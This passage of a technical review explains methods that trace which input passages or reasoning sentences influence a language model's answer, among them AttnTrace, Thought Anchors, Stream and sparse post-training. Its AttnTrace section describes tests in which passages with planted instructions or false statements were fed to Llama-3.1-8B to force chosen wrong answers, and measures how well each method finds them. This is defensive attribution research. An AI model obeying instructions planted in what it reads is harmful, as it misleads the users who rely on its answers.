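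Using AT2 to discard less important passages before asking the model again also improved its answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two passages. This is some evidence that the scores identify useful text, although a passage can be useful to the model without having influenced its first answer.

### When several passages say the same thing

If five passages support an answer, the model may divide its attention among them, so each one looks less important. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured this by replacing irrelevant passages with ones that supported the same answer, keeping the total length fixed. The highest attention weight on any important token fell steadily as the number of supporting passages rose.

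Attention also varies within a passage. A few tokens, often periods, receive most of it, and an average over the whole passage hides them, just as a mean hides one strong link between two sentences. AttnTrace addresses both problems:

1. Split the text into passages.
2. Pick a random 40% of them and run the model on these passages together with its original answer.
3. Average the attention from the answer to each token over all heads and layers.
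4. Score each passage by the average of its five highest tokens.
5. Repeat this for 30 random selections and average each passage's scores.

With five equivalent passages, a selection contains two of them on average, so they compete less for attention.

To know the right answer in advance, Wang and colleagues planted passages that made Llama-3.1-8B give a particular wrong answer, usually five per question. Some contained instructions and others false statements. Each method then named the five passages it considered most important. Besides the methods already described, they tested *TracLLM* (2025), which speeds up ablation by narrowing down the text in stages. The table gives the share of the named passages that were planted, for one dataset of each kind:

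| Method | Instructions | Seconds | False statements | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |

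AT2 did better than plain averaging on all three datasets with planted instructions but worse on all three with false statements. Wang and colleagues suggest that different tasks depend on different heads. If so, one fixed set of coefficients can't suit every task.

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the model could still get the same answer from the other four. Each planted passage was enough by itself, so this test made removing one passage look unusually weak and keeping only one look unusually strong. The table therefore doesn't show that attention is generally more reliable than ablation.

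### Answers that need more than one passage

The opposite problem arises when an answer depends on two passages together. Suppose that the probability of the answer is 0.9 when the model has what it needs and 0.1 when it doesn't:

| Score for each passage | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when only this passage is removed | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gain when only this passage is present | 0.8 | 0 |
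| Average effect, with the other present half the time | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first two methods each miss both passages in one of the cases. The third, which resembles ContextCite, finds both passages in each case but doesn't distinguish between the cases. Its scores also fall as the number of equivalent passages grows. With five, removing one matters only if the other four are missing too, which happens in one of 16 random selections, so each passage scores 0.05.

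Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on answers that required two planted passages. It found 98–99% of them, compared with 91–98% for TracLLM, and ran more than 15 times as fast. About 40% of the passages it returned were planted, which is close to the highest share possible when a method must return five passages and only two are planted.

These methods rank passages but don't indicate where to stop, so users have to guess how many to ask for. If a summary draws on 40 passages, a list of five leaves out most of its sources, and removing any single passage may barely change the summary.

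### When nobody knows the right passage

When no passage has been planted, researchers can compare the scores with evidence that people have marked. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter et al., 2026) does this for language models that choose among fixed answers without writing any text. Like AT2, its method learns a coefficient for each head from the effects of removing parts of the text. The method also uses attention from the positions just before the last one, which accounted for its largest gain over AT2.

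They tested Jevidence on 3,279 questions from seven datasets. In 20 of 24 models, its top choice matched the human marks more often than the top choice of leave-one-out, the removal method that supplied its training data. The two methods did about equally well when one sentence could change the model's answer. Jevidence did better when the text repeated the evidence or when the model could answer without the text.

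This makes it a good way to find supporting evidence, but a passage can support the correct answer without having influenced the model. Cheng and colleagues found that Jevidence could point to evidence for the correct answer even when the model had chosen a wrong one. That evidence helps someone check the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model got it wrong.

To test AttnTrace on GPT-5, whose attention they couldn't read, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5's answers to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's attention instead. They found 92% of the planted instructions, about the same as for Llama's own answers. Llama's attention weights can identify passages that would lead a typical model to the same answer, but they can't show how GPT-5 processed the text. That was enough here because the planted instructions dictated the answer. When an answer has several plausible sources, the two models might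 rely on different ones. To find out which passages affected GPT-5's answer, a researcher would have to remove them and ask it again.

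## Finding the influential sentences in a reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. This reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and each token can draw on all the earlier ones. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues reduced the attention in such traces to one score per sentence to find the sentences that steer the rest of the reasoning. They also measured each sentence's influence in two more direct ways, and the attention scores agreed only weakly with both.

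### From 17 billion weights to 140 scores

The model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 14 billion parameters and 48 layers of 40 heads. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten maths problems that it solves 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A trace of that length has 8.9 million backward-looking weights per head, or 17 billion across all 1,920 heads. They summarised these weights in four steps:

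1. For each head and each pair of sentences, average the weights over all pairs of tokens (SAVIS takes the maximum instead).
2. For each sentence, average the attention it gets from later sentences that are at least four sentences away. The gap keeps attention between neighbours from dominating the score.
3. For each head, calculate the kurtosis of its sentence scores, which measures how far a few values stand out from the rest. Average this over the traces.
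4. Call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads, and average their scores for each sentence. The main results use the top 16.

The first step leaves about 20 million numbers for an average trace, the second leaves about 270,000, and the last leaves 140, one for each sentence except the final four.

As an example, take an earlier sentence of three tokens and a later one of two. If a head's six weights between them are 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02, step 1 gives 0.06. If the earlier sentence is the third of 14, step 2 averages this with the values from the other sentences between the seventh and the fourteenth. Ten of the 14 sentences get a score this way. Here are two possible heads:

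| Head | Scores of the ten sentences | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 for one sentence, 0.01 for nine | 8.1 |
| B | 0.02 for five sentences, 0.01 for five | 1.0 |

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the differences from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Fourth powers make a single large difference count heavily, so head A looks like a receiver head and head B does not.

Kurtosis doesn't measure how much total attention the sentences get, so dividing all of head A's scores by 100 would leave its kurtosis at 8.1. Kurtosis also depends on the number of sentences. In a trace of 140 sentences, one that stands out from 139 equal ones gives a kurtosis of 138. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), a small replication, warns that differences between models can come from the length of their traces or from how a program splits them into sentences.

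### Which sentences the heads pick out

Some heads were consistently more selective than others. The heads' kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. Receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between the scores from pairs of the top 16. However, randomly chosen heads averaged 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

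Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight kinds. Receiver heads gave the most attention to sentences that make a plan ("Let me compute each term"), express doubt ("Wait, is that always the case?") or check earlier work. Calculations, which make up a third of all sentences, got very little. The same three kinds also got the most attention in a second reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though the differences were clearest with the top 64 heads rather than the top 16.

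Training for reasoning might have made receiver heads focus more on the sentences they attend to most. In the 14-billion-parameter model, those sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads as in the base model it came from. But Bogdan and colleagues found no such difference for the Llama model and called the conclusion tenuous.

A later experiment suggests that the scores depend heavily on the text itself. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model write 128 traces, then scored the sentences with its receiver heads and with those of a smaller Llama model. On maths problems, the two rankings correlated at 0.70 before the smaller model had trained on the traces and at 0.78 afterwards. Since most of the agreement was there before training, both models' scores probably reflect something like the wording, length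 or position of the sentences. Hartman and colleagues took the increase after training as a sign that the smaller model had inherited the larger one's way of reasoning.

The location of receiver heads also varies. They were more common in the later layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, but Bogdan and colleagues saw no such trend in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to court cases and found the same Llama model's receiver heads mostly in its later layers, 19 to 31. The two studies' results may differ because they used different texts.

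### Removing the receiver heads

To find out whether the model needs these heads, Bogdan and colleagues removed them and had it solve 32 maths problems 16 times each. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers:

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

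Removing 128 heads had no significant effect, whether they were receiver heads or other heads. Removing 512, more than a quarter of the model's heads, produced a significant difference between the two types (p = 0.02). But removing other heads lowered performance by 27 percentage points, and removing receiver heads instead lowered it by only ten more.

The top 16 heads, which supply the sentence scores, are 3% of those 512, so the ablation doesn't show that the model needs these 16 in particular. It also can't show whether the sentences they attend to affect the reasoning. Testing that requires changing the sentences.

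### Rewriting the trace from one sentence on

Bogdan and colleagues' main test of influence uses only the text that the model writes. For each sentence in a trace:

1. Keep the sentence and have the model write the rest of the trace 100 times.
2. Go back to just before the sentence and have the model continue 100 times, so that each continuation starts with a replacement.
3. Discard the continuations whose replacement means much the same as the original. A separate model judges this, and the cut-off discards about half of them overall.
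4. Compare the final answers with and without the sentence.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, which is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's probability without the sentence and q is its probability with it. The divergence is 0 if the sentence doesn't change these probabilities.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations with the correct answer rises sharply. If that share rose from 40% to 90%, and all the other continuations answered 20, the sentence's importance would be 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

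An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer. It misses sentence 13, which sets up the right calculation but doesn't carry it out. This method scores calculations highest, while resampling scores plans and expressions of doubt highest. Sentences that check earlier work score low under resampling, even though receiver heads attend to them heavily.

In the court cases, the most influential sentences under resampling mostly recalled facts. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect this is because a judgment depends on weighing many facts, while a maths solution follows a plan. The importance of planning sentences may therefore be specific to maths.

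In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticise KL divergence because it doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the share of correct answers. In the example above, a sentence that lowered that share from 90% to 40% would score 0.55 and also look important. Shifts among irrelevant answers can raise the score too. And if nearly all the replacements mean the same as the original, only a few continuations remain to compare, a problem that Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge.

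Du and colleagues instead measured how much each step changed the probability of the model's final answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps clearly changed it by more than 0.1, and about 0.5% did so in the model's longer "thinking" mode. In correct answers, expressions of doubt were among the kinds of step most likely to have such an effect. But language models did poorly when asked to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. In one trace, two steps suggested looking for an error, but only the second had an effect, raising the probability from about 52% to 94%.

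Resampling can also miss influential content because the model may express the same idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the idea each time it returns and counts how many removals it takes to keep it out of the trace. The paper measures importance only on traces where the idea stays out.

### Blocking attention to one sentence

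In the other test, Bogdan and colleagues left the text unchanged but blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, as the model processed the rest of the trace. They measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token, then averaged these changes by sentence. This gives the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

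In the binary problem, blocking the sentence that introduces a check of the model's answer of 20 bits had a large effect on two later sentences. One gives the conflicting answer of 19 bits, and the other attributes the conflict to the leading zeros. These links make sense, but they would take a long search to find on a token map.

The model never trained on text with a sentence blocked, so some of the change may be a reaction to the blocking itself. Blocking can also understate a sentence's effect if another sentence repeats its content. In the binary problem, for example, two consecutive sentences give the decimal value as 419,430, so the model can still get the number from one when the other is blocked.

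Repeated wording may also create misleading links between sentences. JeaniceK and colleagues deleted sentences instead of blocking them, and found a link between two sentences 16 apart that both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". They suspect that induction heads, which copy earlier wording, produced this link and several others like it. If so, the earlier sentence helped the model predict the words without contributing to the argument.

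### Weak agreement and two ways to read it

Bogdan and colleagues compared the three measures within each trace. For the comparisons with attention, they averaged each sentence's effects on sentences further ahead, since the receiver scores also leave out neighbours:

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 57% |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 | 56% |
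| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 57% |
| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 62% |

The last column estimates how often the two measures would agree on the order of two randomly chosen items, assuming the measures follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%.

Bogdan and colleagues consider this a useful level of agreement. The correlation between attention and resampling was positive in 18 of 20 traces, even though the two measures capture different aspects of influence and resampling is noisy. They measure one sentence's effect on a later one as how often the later sentence appears with the earlier one minus how often it appears without it. With 100 continuations for one condition and about 50 for the other, this difference has a standard error of up to 0.09, and some of the links they describe are only 0.06 to 0.12. Noise of this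 size would hide part of any real agreement. They also point out that attention scores take little compute because they don't require running the model again.

A ranking only slightly better than chance may not help much in finding the few sentences that matter. In the binary problem, sentence 13 had the most influence under resampling, but it isn't among the six sentences that Bogdan and colleagues give as examples of high receiver-head attention. JeaniceK and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation of 0.23 between importance and average attention. Attention mostly went to recent sentences, and most of the influential sentences got less than average. This comparison is only a rough check because it used few cases and wasn't restricted to receiver heads.

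Position might also account for some of the agreement. Later sentences share attention with more other sentences, which lowers their receiver scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises the scores. If the effect of resampling a sentence also changes with its position in the trace, the two measures could correlate without any link between attention and influence. Bogdan and colleagues checked for signs that position invalidates their findings and found none, but they did not correct the scores for it.

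Du and colleagues list *Thought Anchors* among the attention-based methods that lack causal evidence. This is a little harsh, since Bogdan and colleagues did compare attention with two causal measures, though they found only weak support for it. In their 2026 slides, Macar and colleagues still say that text-based methods and methods based on the model's internals converge on the same sentences. This describes the averages for plans and expressions of doubt better than individual sentences.

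A correlation over all sentences may also be the wrong test. If 2% of sentences matter, a trace of 144 has about three of them, and the correlation mostly reflects how the measures rank the other 141. Whether those three receive high attention has little effect on the correlation of 0.22. A more useful test would count how many of the most influential sentences are among the ten with the highest attention.

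Removing the receiver heads and then resampling would test whether they transmit a sentence's influence. *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* reports this test. If receiver heads transmit the influence of plans, removing them should make plans less important, but the plans' importance doubled. Removing random heads also raised it. The test used one problem and 12 continuations, which is far too little data to show whether receiver heads transmit influence.

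### Sentences that the model can do without

A sentence can also count as important if the model can't reach the answer without it. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) took the part of each correct trace that leads up to the answer and deleted sentences from it one by one, as long as the model could still give the right answer and the remaining text was reasonably likely. In the same 14-billion-parameter model, about 28% of the sentences remained.

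Gradients, which measure how strongly later sentences respond to earlier ones, determined the order of deletion. Deleting in random order left 30–32%, only slightly more than the gradient-based order, so many different sets of sentences are probably enough for the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors to distinguish essential sentences from removable ones. The classifiers were right at least 80% of the time, and their predictions were only weakly related to a sentence's kind, position or length. A plan can be decisive when the model writes it but removable once the calculations that follow it are in the text, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the special role of plans in *Thought Anchors*.

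The classifiers worked best with vectors from all layers. Information about a sentence's importance therefore seems to be spread throughout the model, and 16 attention heads can capture only part of it.

### What a sentence average hides

A sentence in these traces averages about 29 tokens, so one cell of the sentence map combines over 800 token weights. The cell can't show whether later sentences attended to a number, a word such as "Wait", or the full stop. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that averaging may have hidden such patterns in their court cases, and propose looking only at the tokens that carry a sentence's main claim.

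Full stops matter because they can be attention sinks. A map of only the reasoning leaves out the first token, which is usually the strongest sink and belongs to the prompt, but it still includes each sentence's punctuation. Averaging over a sentence's tokens dilutes the full stop's weight more in longer sentences. If a full stop receives 0.1 of a later token's attention, it adds 0.02 to the score of a five-token sentence but only 0.0025 to that of a 40-token sentence. In the binary problem, doubts and checks are often very short ("Let me check that."), while many calculations contain long strings of digits, so part of the difference between kinds of sentences could come from their length. Adding up the weights within each earlier sentence, instead of averaging them, would show whether receiver heads still attend more to plans and doubts than to calculations.

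## Pruning the map of a text of up to 100,000 tokens

Bogdan and colleagues averaged every attention weight in traces of about 4,000 tokens to find receiver heads. At 100,000 tokens, each map has more than 500 times as many weights, and saving them all takes terabytes. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) searches for the small part of each map that a model needs and leaves out the rest. Other researchers retrain a model to use fewer links, and some recent models select a few thousand tokens before computing any attention weights.

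### Where the terabytes come from

A map of 100,000 tokens has ten billion cells, which take up 20 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Rosser and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 4B as their example. It has 34 layers of eight heads, which makes 272 maps and a total of 5.44 terabytes (TB). They report 3.84 TB, enough for only 192 maps, so they probably multiplied incorrectly.

A careful program could store much less:

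| What the program stores | Size |
|---|---|
| One complete map | 20 GB |
| All 272 complete maps | 5.44 TB |
| Only the weights on current and earlier tokens | 2.72 TB |
| The same, without cells outside the local layers' windows | About 0.5 TB |

The last row reflects Gemma 3's design, in which five out of every six layers attend only to a window of 1,024 tokens (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025, *The Sparse Frontier*). But even half a terabyte is far more than the 40 to 80 GB of memory on an A100, a widely used graphics processor.

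Storage is only a problem for someone who wants all the rows. One row takes 200 kilobytes per head, or 54 megabytes for all 272 heads. A reader who already knows which token to inspect, like the users of iScore, can easily save that token's row for every head.

### Why the model never stores its own map

Models can process 100,000 tokens on such processors because they don't keep the map either. Most use *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) or a later version of it. A graphics processor has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Standard attention writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to mix the values. FlashAttention instead loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory and finishes the work on each block there.

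The difficulty is that softmax divides by a total over the whole row, which the program doesn't know until it has seen every block. Dao and colleagues solve this by keeping the highest score so far, a running sum and a running output for each row, and rescaling them when a higher score arrives. Suppose that the first block contains scores of 0 and 1 for tokens with values of 10 and 20, and the second contains a score of 2 for a token with a value of 30:

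| | After the first block | After the second block |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of e^(score − highest score) | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Output | 17.3 | 25.8 |

When the program reaches the score of 2, it multiplies the old sum by e^(1 − 2), which gives 0.50, and adds 1 for the new token. The new output is (0.50 × 17.3 + 1 × 30)/1.50, or 25.8. Ordinary softmax gives the same result, with weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

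In a test with a GPT-2 model and texts of 1,024 tokens, this reduced main memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The program ran faster because moving the map in and out of memory had taken more time than computing it. It did 13% more arithmetic operations, because it recomputes the weights during training instead of storing them.

Software that displays attention therefore has to use the slower standard method or recompute the weights. Recomputing a single weight is easy, since it equals e^(score − highest score) divided by the final sum. For the third token above, this is 1/1.50 = 0.67.

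A program could also compute the weights one block at a time, add each block to a sentence average and then discard it. This would take almost no extra memory, and the same approach works for the maximum that SAVIS displays. The program would need terabytes only if it saved every weight for later, which many summaries don't require. But it would still have to compute all the weights, and the user would have to choose the summary in advance.

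### How Stream searches a map

Stream adapts an existing method for speeding up attention and needs no retraining. It works separately on each head:

1. Cut the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence.
2. For one block of queries, divide the text into k stretches of keys.
3. Cut each stretch in half. Score each half by the highest match between any query in the query block and any key in the half's first usable block.
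4. Keep the k halves with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every remaining stretch is a single block.
6. Run the model with attention only to the remaining blocks, and check whether it still produces the same next two tokens.
7. Repeat the process with other values of k to find the smallest one that passes.

Suppose there are 16 key blocks and k is 2. In the first round, Stream compares four stretches, blocks 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16, by checking only the first block of each. If block 12 contains the best match in the text but block 9 looks irrelevant, Stream may discard blocks 9–12. The search works well only if the first block of a stretch is representative of the others.

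In return, the search is fast. A text of 100,000 tokens has 3,125 blocks of 32. With k = 32, each query block needs about seven rounds of 64 comparisons, or 448 comparisons instead of 3,125. The search produces a list of 100,000 block positions per head. At four bytes per position, the lists for all 272 heads take about 0.1 GB.

Rosser and colleagues found support for leaving the first three layers unpruned, because attention there is more spread out and pruning it harms the model's predictions.

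### What was left after pruning

The first experiment repeated part of *Thought Anchors* with a smaller model from the same family, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Rosser and colleagues divided its reasoning traces into chunks of 32 tokens instead of sentences. In traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, Stream removed 97–99% of the links without changing the two tokens the model produced. Columns that stood out in the full maps were still visible in the pruned ones.

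The pruned maps took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full ones. Removing 97–99% of the links accounts for only a factor of about 30 to 100. Most of the rest comes from storing one position for each block of 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells and none of the weights inside it.

The other main experiment used needle tests of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens with Gemma 3 1B. For these tests, k was the smallest number of blocks that let the model retrieve two consecutive tokens of the needle. Stream removed 90–96% of the links, and the path to the needle was still visible in the example maps. Rosser and colleagues present the method as suitable for a million tokens, but the longest text in these experiments was 20,000 tokens.

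It is unclear whether the percentages include the half of each map that a backward-looking model can't use. In one test of 1,000 tokens, or 32 blocks, the model found the needle when Stream kept six key blocks per query block (k = 6), but not when it kept three. With k = 6, at most 177 of the 528 usable blocks remained, so Stream removed about 66% of the usable links, or 83% of the whole map.

Heavy pruning is plausible, since other methods also get good results with it. Nawrot and colleagues tested six such methods on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, removing up to 95% of the links. Models tolerated more pruning on longer inputs, as in Stream's needle tests, but the amount depended on the task.

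A heavily pruned map can still be too large to read. If Stream removed 99% of a map of 100,000 tokens, each head would still have 100 million cells left, in about 100,000 blocks of 32 × 32. Many of those cells would also be unimportant. In *MTraining*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed that the strong weights in long texts tend to form vertical and diagonal lines, and a diagonal line through a block touches only 32 of its 1,024 cells.

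### What Stream can't show

Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for Stream. It traces only attention, but information also passes through the feed-forward layers and is carried from layer to layer in each position's own vector. Stream scores how well queries and keys match but ignores the values, so an attention sink can take up one of the k places while contributing almost nothing. In the reasoning traces, the problem statement and the final answer consistently received the most attention. Rosser and colleagues think this was probably due to sinks at the start and attention to nearby text at the end.

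They came closest to tracing a cause in the needle test, which failed with k = 3 and succeeded with k = 6. They followed the links found only in the successful run from the needle to the output. The information seemed to take two routes, one through two blocks just after the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks. But the larger k added as many as three blocks for every query block in every head, and most of these probably had nothing to do with the needle. Adding only the links on the two routes to the failed run would have tested whether they were enough to make it succeed.

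The success criterion is also weak. Rosser and colleagues did find that a model that reproduced two tokens usually reproduced the whole output, but predicting the next two tokens of a reasoning trace may require very little of the trace. Vakilian and colleagues found that the last 96 tokens were enough for most of the confident, correct predictions they tested. A pruned map could therefore pass Stream's test even if it had lost the link to a plan, thousands of tokens earlier, that determined the course of the solution.

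Pruning is uneven because k is the same for every row. With k = 6, the sixth query block keeps all its available blocks, while the last block in a text of 20,000 tokens keeps about 1%. Rosser and colleagues attribute the failures they saw with needles near the end of long texts to this unevenness. The question always comes at the end, wherever the needle is, so the damage may occur in the rows where the model processes the needle.

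It is hard to say how much pruning caused these failures. Rosser and colleagues set k with a number s between 0 and 1, which they call effective sparsity:

k = 1 + (T/b − 1) × s, rounded down

T is the number of tokens and b is the block size. The paper describes a larger s as more pruning, but in its formula a larger s keeps more blocks. For 8,192 tokens in blocks of 32, s = 0.1 keeps 26 blocks per row and s = 0.9 keeps 230. The failures occurred above 8,000 tokens when s was 0.1 or more, which means the model kept at least a tenth of the blocks if the formula is right, but may have lost as little as a tenth if the description is right.

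Stream also selected different receiver heads for traces of different lengths. In longer traces, these heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, as in *Thought Anchors*, but in shorter ones they attended most to calculations. Rosser and colleagues say that receiver heads became harder to identify as the traces grew longer and that their results need further support. A list of receiver heads from short traces may therefore be unreliable for long ones.

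### Training a model to use fewer links

Stream looks for links that an existing model can do without. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the model by adding a gate to every link. Each gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and its value multiplies the attention weight. The gate between positions i and j is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A dot product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a dot product of −5 gives 0.007.

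Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of open gates, which training tries to make as small as possible. To keep the model from simply closing every gate, Draye and colleagues require its prediction loss to stay at or below a target τ. Training minimises

expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

and adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and accurate prediction counts for more. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and closing gates counts for more. Nobody has to decide in advance how many links each head may keep.

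These gates can remove every link in a row, whereas α-entmax always leaves at least one. Like the gates that Qiu and colleagues tested, they greatly reduced the attention sink. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token was close to zero from layer 5 onward, while in the original it stayed high.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Text length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
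| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Links left in an average map | About 5 of 2,080 | About 580 of 131,000 |

The last row assumes that the percentages refer to the backward-looking half of the map. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so they predicted text slightly worse than before. OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of standard tests.

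Draye and colleagues showed how a penalty on links can make attention easier to read by training small models, with one head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spread information about each digit over all the positions. With the penalty, each digit of the answer attended in the first layer to the two digits above it in the sum. In the next layer, it attended to the carried 1 only when there was a carry.

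For the language models, they measured the size of circuits, the sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. They ranked the attention heads by how much replacing each one's output changed the model's preference for the right answer. They then counted how many top heads they had to keep, with the others frozen, to preserve 90% of that preference. For copying a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the retrained one nine. Across all the tasks, circuits in the retrained models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

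Another comparison traced how the word "large" leads GPT-2 to complete "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the retrained model, compared with more than 40 heads in the original. Because the closed links can't contribute anything, this kind of analysis took minutes instead of hours.

In a preliminary test at 8,192 tokens, far short of 100,000, a version of Llama 3.2 1B that kept about 0.4% of its attention links scored 0.919 on a needle-in-a-haystack test, and a version with all its links scored 0.918. Draye and colleagues didn't analyse circuits at this length, and they describe interpretation at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge. If 0.4% of the links also remained at 100,000 tokens, each head would still have about 20 million of them.

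### Whether the retrained model explains the original

The retrained model can explain why the original gave an answer only if the two work in the same way, and the evidence that they do is weak. On two tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads in the retrained GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. Draye and colleagues also compared each retrained head's links with an equal number of the strongest links in the corresponding original head. Only 5–10% matched, versus 2–5% for heads paired at random. Attention sinks may explain part of the mismatch, since they account for many of the strongest links in the original and almost none in the retrained model's later layers.

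Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that Draye co-wrote, that the result suggests many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The low overlap points to a different explanation, because if training had only removed noise, the surviving links should mostly be the strongest original ones. Draye and colleagues say that training reorganises the computation and that they didn't aim to preserve the original circuits.

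The retrained model's maps are therefore best used to explain the retrained model. A developer could release that model instead of the original, but its predictions would be slightly worse and it would need extra training, which took 14 days on one processor for OLMo. Barez and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation. For a model already in use, Stream's pruned maps are more relevant despite their faults, because they come from the model itself.

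Fewer links don't necessarily make attention a better explanation. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this on three text classification tasks and found only a weak relationship between an input word and the internal vector at the same position. A short list of attended positions therefore didn't give a short list of influential words. Draye and colleagues reduce the links in every layer, which should leave less mixing between positions. Their circuit tests also measure effects on the output directly, so they are stronger evidence than sparse maps alone.

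### Models that select tokens before attending

To save computation, some large models now use sparse attention, in which each position attends to only a small selection of the others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version in which a small component, the lightning indexer, scores every earlier token for each query. Every head in the layer then computes attention over the same 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. For a query at the end of a 100,000-token text, that is about 2% of the text.

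DeepSeek's researchers first trained the indexer to match the existing model's attention, summed over all its heads. They then trained the indexer and the model together with the selection in place. The indexer's scores therefore approximate one combined attention map per layer. The scores still cover every pair of tokens, about five billion for a text of 100,000, but the indexer takes little compute because it has few heads and uses low-precision arithmetic.

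A token outside the selection has a weight of exactly zero in every head of that layer, although its content may still arrive through another token's vector. A selected token didn't necessarily matter, since some or all of the heads may give it almost no weight.

*LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how loose the selection can be. Its model, from the Chinese company Meituan, also uses 2,048 tokens per query. About half of these are always the first 16 tokens of the text and the 1,024 nearest the query. In a needle test of about 6,000 tokens with 77 similar distractor lines, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the right line, against an average of 22% over all lines. The right line stood out, but a reader who took every selected token as relevant would have included much of the irrelevant text. The selection would have to be stricter in a longer text, since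 2,048 tokens is about a third of this one.

Only 56–66% of the selected tokens were among the 2,048 with the highest weights in a full attention map, but the selection covered 95–98% of the full map's attention because most of the weight was on a few tokens. The model always includes the first tokens and the nearest ones, which receive a lot of attention, so some of that coverage was almost guaranteed. The higher selection rate for the needle is better evidence that the indexer finds relevant distant text.

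Zan and colleagues had to recompute these maps for display because, in normal use, their software never builds the full table of weights or a complete table of which tokens it selected. They also capped the colour scale at 0.001 to make weak links visible, so a weight of 0.001 looks as bright as the highest one, 0.26.

Selections can be even less specific when layers share them. *IndexCache* (2026) questions whether every layer needs its own indexer, and Zan and colleagues' model shares one selection between each pair of layers. A token may then be on the list because one layer needs it, even if the other does not.

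*Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (October 2026) reports that each query may use few tokens while many queries together cover much of a text of 256,000 tokens. The selections therefore may not add up to a short list of important tokens for the whole text, and removing the columns that one query ignores could hide links that a later query depends on.

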